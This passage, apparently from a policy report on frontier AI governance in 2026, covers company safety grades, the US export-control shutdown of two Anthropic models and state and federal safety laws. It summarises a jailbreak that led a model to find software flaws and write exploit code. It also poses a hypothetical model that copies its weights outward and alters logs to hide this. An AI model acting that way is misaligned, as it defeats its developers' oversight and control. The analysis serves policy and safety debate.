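| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
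| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78, about a C−, and the three Chinese ones 0.74, about a D−. But xAI, one of the American companies, scored below two of the Chinese ones. Google DeepMind is also partly a British achievement, since it is American-owned but based in London. None of the companies did well in absolute terms. The best grade for existential safety was a D+, and the reviewers called the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate".

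The index relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, so a careful company that publishes little can get a low grade, and the institute cannot verify the companies' claims. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a grade depends on one person's judgement. The institute is also an advocate in this debate. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

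Relying on published documents probably disadvantages Chinese companies, which face more binding rules at home and have less of a tradition of publishing safety policies. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. The reviewers still concluded that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

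American companies also lead in keeping the promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk that the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all American, signed and have since published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) also signed, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish full frameworks, more than a year after the deadline.

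Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai), made their own commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open. The text resembles the White House commitments of 2023, and compliance appears to be no better. The index found no published safety framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu and criticised all three for deferring to the government instead of doing their own safety research.

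The American companies' better documents have also become weaker. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, did in the third version of its safety policy. These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which did not depend on competitors. One reviewer's complaint about a "moving goalpost" is fair, because a limit does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it as its models get close.

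The companies' argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, which would leave the world no safer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each would stop only if its main rivals, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms that all could verify.

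### Whether voluntary rules adapt faster than law

The administration prefers promises to regulation. On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump appealed to the companies' self-interest, telling reporters that they would police one another because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

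Supporters can also argue that voluntary rules are flexible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and use the same approach in countries with different legal systems. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

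Voluntary rules are faster to write than laws. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while Congress has passed no law on frontier models in the three years since the first commitments. The accord also responded to new events. The 2023 commitments covered testing for cyber abilities and for models' control of other systems, but the accord directly addresses models that break into systems on their own, which had become an urgent problem by 2026.

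Compliance has been much less impressive. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, the average company could show that it had done only about half of what it promised. The government did not follow up, and the 2023 commitments stayed vague. The retreat from pause pledges shows that companies can also use flexibility to loosen a rule when it becomes burdensome, which is when the public most needs the rule.

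Companies sometimes restrain themselves even when it hurts their business. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues report. This protected the public, but no law required it and the choice was OpenAI's. Voluntary rules tend to work best with companies that are already careful. xAI signed the same accord, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team when it graded the company.

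Binding rules have a mixed record too. Mistral came last in the index although it is based in the European Union, which has the most developed AI law. But the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, after the evidence for the index was collected, so Mistral's ranking is little evidence of how the law works when enforced. Wang and colleagues caution that there is not yet much evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

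The limited evidence favours backing the promises with some law. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American state and European legal deadlines approached, though many still lack measurable limits or independent audits. A law could require an audit and publication of the results, and leave the test methods to standards that experts revise each year. If it applied to every American developer, it would also partly address the companies' objection to pausing alone, because it would remove the fear of falling behind a careless American rival, though not a Chinese one.

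## The 2026 shutdown of two Claude models and the unpublished testing framework

Three and a half months before the White House accord, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories, to withdraw its two most capable models from the market. The department acted through a private letter, without a court order or a public rule. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

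### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged that no safeguards available at the time were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It gave the model only to selected organisations, including partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme.

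The announcement led to Executive Order 14409 (the June 2026 order). The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness. Trump signed a softer version in private on 2 June. The law firm Taft reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the White House had cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

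The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get a model early to strengthen their defences.

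The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. The order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section. It does not limit powers that agencies hold under other laws, such as export control, and another clause of the order expressly preserves those powers.

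The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the voluntary design. A major developer might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal computers holding sensitive details about the models would also attract hackers.

### The launch and the letter

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

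On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

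### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS normally controls exports by listing items in public regulations. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments help review the application. BIS can instead use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.

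The government has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually concern specific customers and often come before a broader public rule. It calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026).

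A "foreign person" here includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. On the government's reading, Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a French engineer in San Francisco use Fable, even if she was its employee.

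Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the letter gave it no time to build one, so it switched the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended this result and used export controls to achieve it. The account of that Friday supports this view, since officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether.

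The letter also relied on some odd legal provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one covers military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter applied to foreigners from any country. The department did not explain which military intelligence use it feared. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

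Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in that law and whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

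### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's request. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might claim to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

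Some answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That could include instructions for building cyberattack tools. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

Access is the hardest to fit into the law. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. Harvard Law Review compares access to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, can be a deemed export, but giving them the version a computer runs is not, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

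The government could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software. A rival can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and use them to train its own model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But distillation, like reconstructing source code, takes a great deal of effort, so the comparison with ordinary software still favours Anthropic's users.

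In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still found the government's legal authority plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Whether the government had the authority to impose them remains unsettled, and it could send a similar letter to another developer.

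### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, gave the fullest public defence. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by pausing access.

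Officials also wanted time to prepare. One told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration so that it could strengthen national security systems first, and that other companies' models had not reached that level. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. There is a good argument for acting quickly, because officials who hear of a hole in a powerful hacking model's safeguards cannot know on the first day how large it is, and a successful attack, unlike a shutdown, cannot be undone.

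Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor flaws that were already known. Its later tests, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model tested could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

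Anthropic also defended its safeguards. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. Nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

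More than 100 security leaders and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on Sunday 14 June. According to SC Media, they said models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, a defensive task, and that other available models could do the same work. They also said programmers need such tools to repair old and new software before adversaries find the flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's findings. She had read the report, which Anthropic had shown her.

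The available evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was. Most of it comes from Anthropic, but the government has published nothing to rebut it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has a stronger case on whether Anthropic should have paused voluntarily, because the company developed a fix in less than three weeks and the pause might have been short.

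The motive is harder to judge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials worried that a partner with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell how much each of these concerns mattered.

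### Restoration and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Fable stayed under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

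Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic promised the government prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for testing, and early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security.

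Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about specific scores.

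OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The delay did less damage than the Fable shutdown because the public did not yet depend on GPT-5.6.

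The two episodes worried America's allies. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that foreigners must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese. Five Democratic U.S. senators made the same point in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) and noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled after the shutdown. The shutdown may not have caused that rise, but customers have reason to avoid a supplier whose government may cut them off without notice.

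### What has leaked about the testing framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials previewed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House has not published the framework.

The testing framework is unpublished, but sources described its contents to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them, and employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single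 agency in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers will then examine something close to the final product, but they will find problems when a delay costs the developer most.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, both American and foreign, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Another source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which does not matter to China.

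That explains why the framework cannot control Alibaba, but not why American open-weight developers are exempt. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so testing it before release is especially valuable. The exemption may do little harm while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but open-weight models will keep improving. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

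Companies outside the meeting had to guess at the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that even companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to the framework and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could stop Britain's AI Security Institute from testing American models before release.

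The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged government documents, such as internal deliberations. The exemption for privileged documents seems a poor fit for the final text of a programme that officials had already previewed to companies.

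The administration has good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, but it could publish which models the framework covers, who reviews them and how a company can contest a decision. In September, a coalition of 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump for this kind of information in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them.

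### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

The American framework does not appear to work like a licensing law, under which a company needs permission to act and can usually find out the conditions for getting it and appeal a refusal. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no known law, and the order forbids agencies from using its section on frontier models to create a permit requirement.

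The administration's conduct suggests that the voluntary route is not voluntary in practice. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. By then OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. One person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps together create a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only.

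This is a fair description of how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July 2026, but the government's power has limits. The export controls became a total ban only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. A company that verified its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. A court might also reject the idea that access is an export. OpenAI's cooperation does not prove it acted out of fear, since it had already been working with the government on testing.

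A Commerce Department spokesman defended the government's approach by pointing out that the government had addressed its concerns about Anthropic in two weeks. Congress could not have passed a law that quickly, but officials could act just as fast under a law that gave them emergency powers and companies a right to see the evidence and appeal. Transformer supports government oversight of dangerous models but calls the present arrangement the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and officials imposed it after release.

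The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving his own party's campaign early access to a model, or delaying a competitor of a company his family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Officials with the same discretion could let a favoured company release a dangerous model, which would be worse for safety.

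Under the 2023 order, officials could demand developers' test results but could not stop a release. By July 2026, officials had shown that they could stop one, but developers still had no general federal duty to notify them before releasing a model. Anthropic and the five senators want Congress to replace this arrangement with a public law, and several bills would create a formal approval process. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

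### China's registration of AI services

China openly requires approval under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this rule to most chatbots open to the public. The provider tests its own model and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which can run further tests. The process, which Chinese law calls "filing", works much like a licence because a company may not offer such a service to the public without completing it.

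A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks, and the provider must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

The standard's first group of risks concerns political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Others include discrimination, violations of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The standard also urges providers to watch for longer-term dangers, such as help with malware or biological weapons, but its required tests don't measure either ability. A chatbot could therefore pass by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still be very good at breaking into computers, which is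 the kind of much more serious danger the American framework targets.

China is more open about its procedure. Companies can read the regulation and the standard before they apply, and the regulator publishes the names of registered services. There were 302 by the end of 2024. The regulator does not publish test results or its reasons for turning companies down, and local officials have considerable discretion. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights for the rest of the world without registering. Both China and the United States have therefore left a gap for open-weight models.

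## State safety laws and the missing federal statute

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Congress has not, although members of both parties have drafted bills, and the White House has tried to stop states from passing their own laws.

### What the three state laws require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law that is less strict than SB 1047.

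New York's RAISE Act also became milder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with wording close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

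All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in the 2023 order. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a start-up with less revenue that trains such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but does not have to write a safety framework.

California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model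 has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model weights. It must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, which the testing promised to the White House in 2023 did not clearly cover.

Each company decides how much risk its framework allows. California can penalise a company that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them, but not one that openly adopts weak rules. A company may also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped companies from retreating from their pause pledges, though it would have made them explain why.

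| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

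The main Illinois addition is the audit. New York considered a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. The White House accord has the same weakness, but in Illinois a company that skips the audit breaks the law.

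SB 53 bars companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar protections and channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's act has neither, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

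In each state, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the Illinois maximum at $3 million for a repeated violation, which is 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company might worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit.

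### One incident under three laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March 2027, engineers at a large developer find that a model helping with the company's own programming has been trying to copy its weights to an outside server and altering its activity logs to hide the attempts. The model was not being tested at the time, and nobody has been hurt.

The company has to decide whether the altered logs are a "critical safety incident", which California's law defines in four categories. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has occurred. The fourth category requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The altered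 logs fit this category if the company accepts that the risk is materially higher.

If the company reaches that conclusion at once, it must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning and to California by 23 March. The New York report goes to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The California report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the model's actions posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California would require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

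None of the laws directly requires the company to switch the model off or tell the public. But the company's framework has to explain how it responds to such incidents. If the company promised in its framework to shut the model down, leaving it running could be a violation. A safety engineer who believed managers were hiding the incident could go to California's attorney general, and the company could not legally fire her for it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public might learn of the incident only through an anonymised yearly summary, which the state is to publish from 2027.

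If the model had tried to copy its weights without deceiving anyone, California might not require a report. It also might not require one when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone or doing enormous damage. This gap is serious because several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside systems.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies and their allies in Washington began trying to block state laws before any of the three frontier laws existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and offered no federal safety rules in their place. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that Senate rules restrict such bills to budget matters, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal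 broadband money. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general joined Democrats in opposing the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Republican leaders were promoting similar language again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but left it out of the final text.

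Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband funding. The order could not cancel any state law by itself.

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which is not a frontier safety law. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list. The order also failed to deter the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year.

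In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It was a more serious proposal because it offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. The preemption would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the preemption clause could cover all three frontier laws.

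Some of the draft's federal rules were better than the state laws they would have replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so a company would have had to report more near misses. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring. In the example above, the company might have had to report the attempt to copy the weights but not the altered logs.

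The preemption clause drew opposition from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping. That assessment is fair, because the clause could have removed state duties that were already in force, or soon would be, while the federal government was still building the agency to replace them.

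The sponsors responded within seven weeks by introducing the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with four co-sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, it would have overridden state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. This override was narrower than the June clause, but still covered the core of the three state laws. The bill's definition of an incident was broader than California's. The text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) includes any loss of control, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk.

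Congress did not act on the bill quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating their own draft, which would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The federal bills of late 2026 come much closer to the coalition's position.

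### Three federal proposals in December 2026

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

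| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control on models | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding federal safety standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and an emergency power would start almost at once |

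The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control over releases into an open licensing system. If it had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would at least have known which permission they needed. But every covered model would have to wait for approval, including those that turn out to be safe.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, which matters because a model can escape control or attack other systems without being released. CAISI could also require companies to keep human oversight of their research and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

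The choice of tester depends partly on money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal for mandatory assessments, says that such a requirement can work only as far as CAISI has the staff to carry it out. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This favours the design of the SAFE AI Act, but CAISI's funding of about $15 million would be far too little to do the testing. Private testers would need less public money, but they could have the same conflict of interest as the accord's auditors.

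The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer. The hospital might not have to prove which engineer was careless, which would be hard for an outsider to do. Hashim and colleagues do not describe a comparable scheme in the other two bills. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations.

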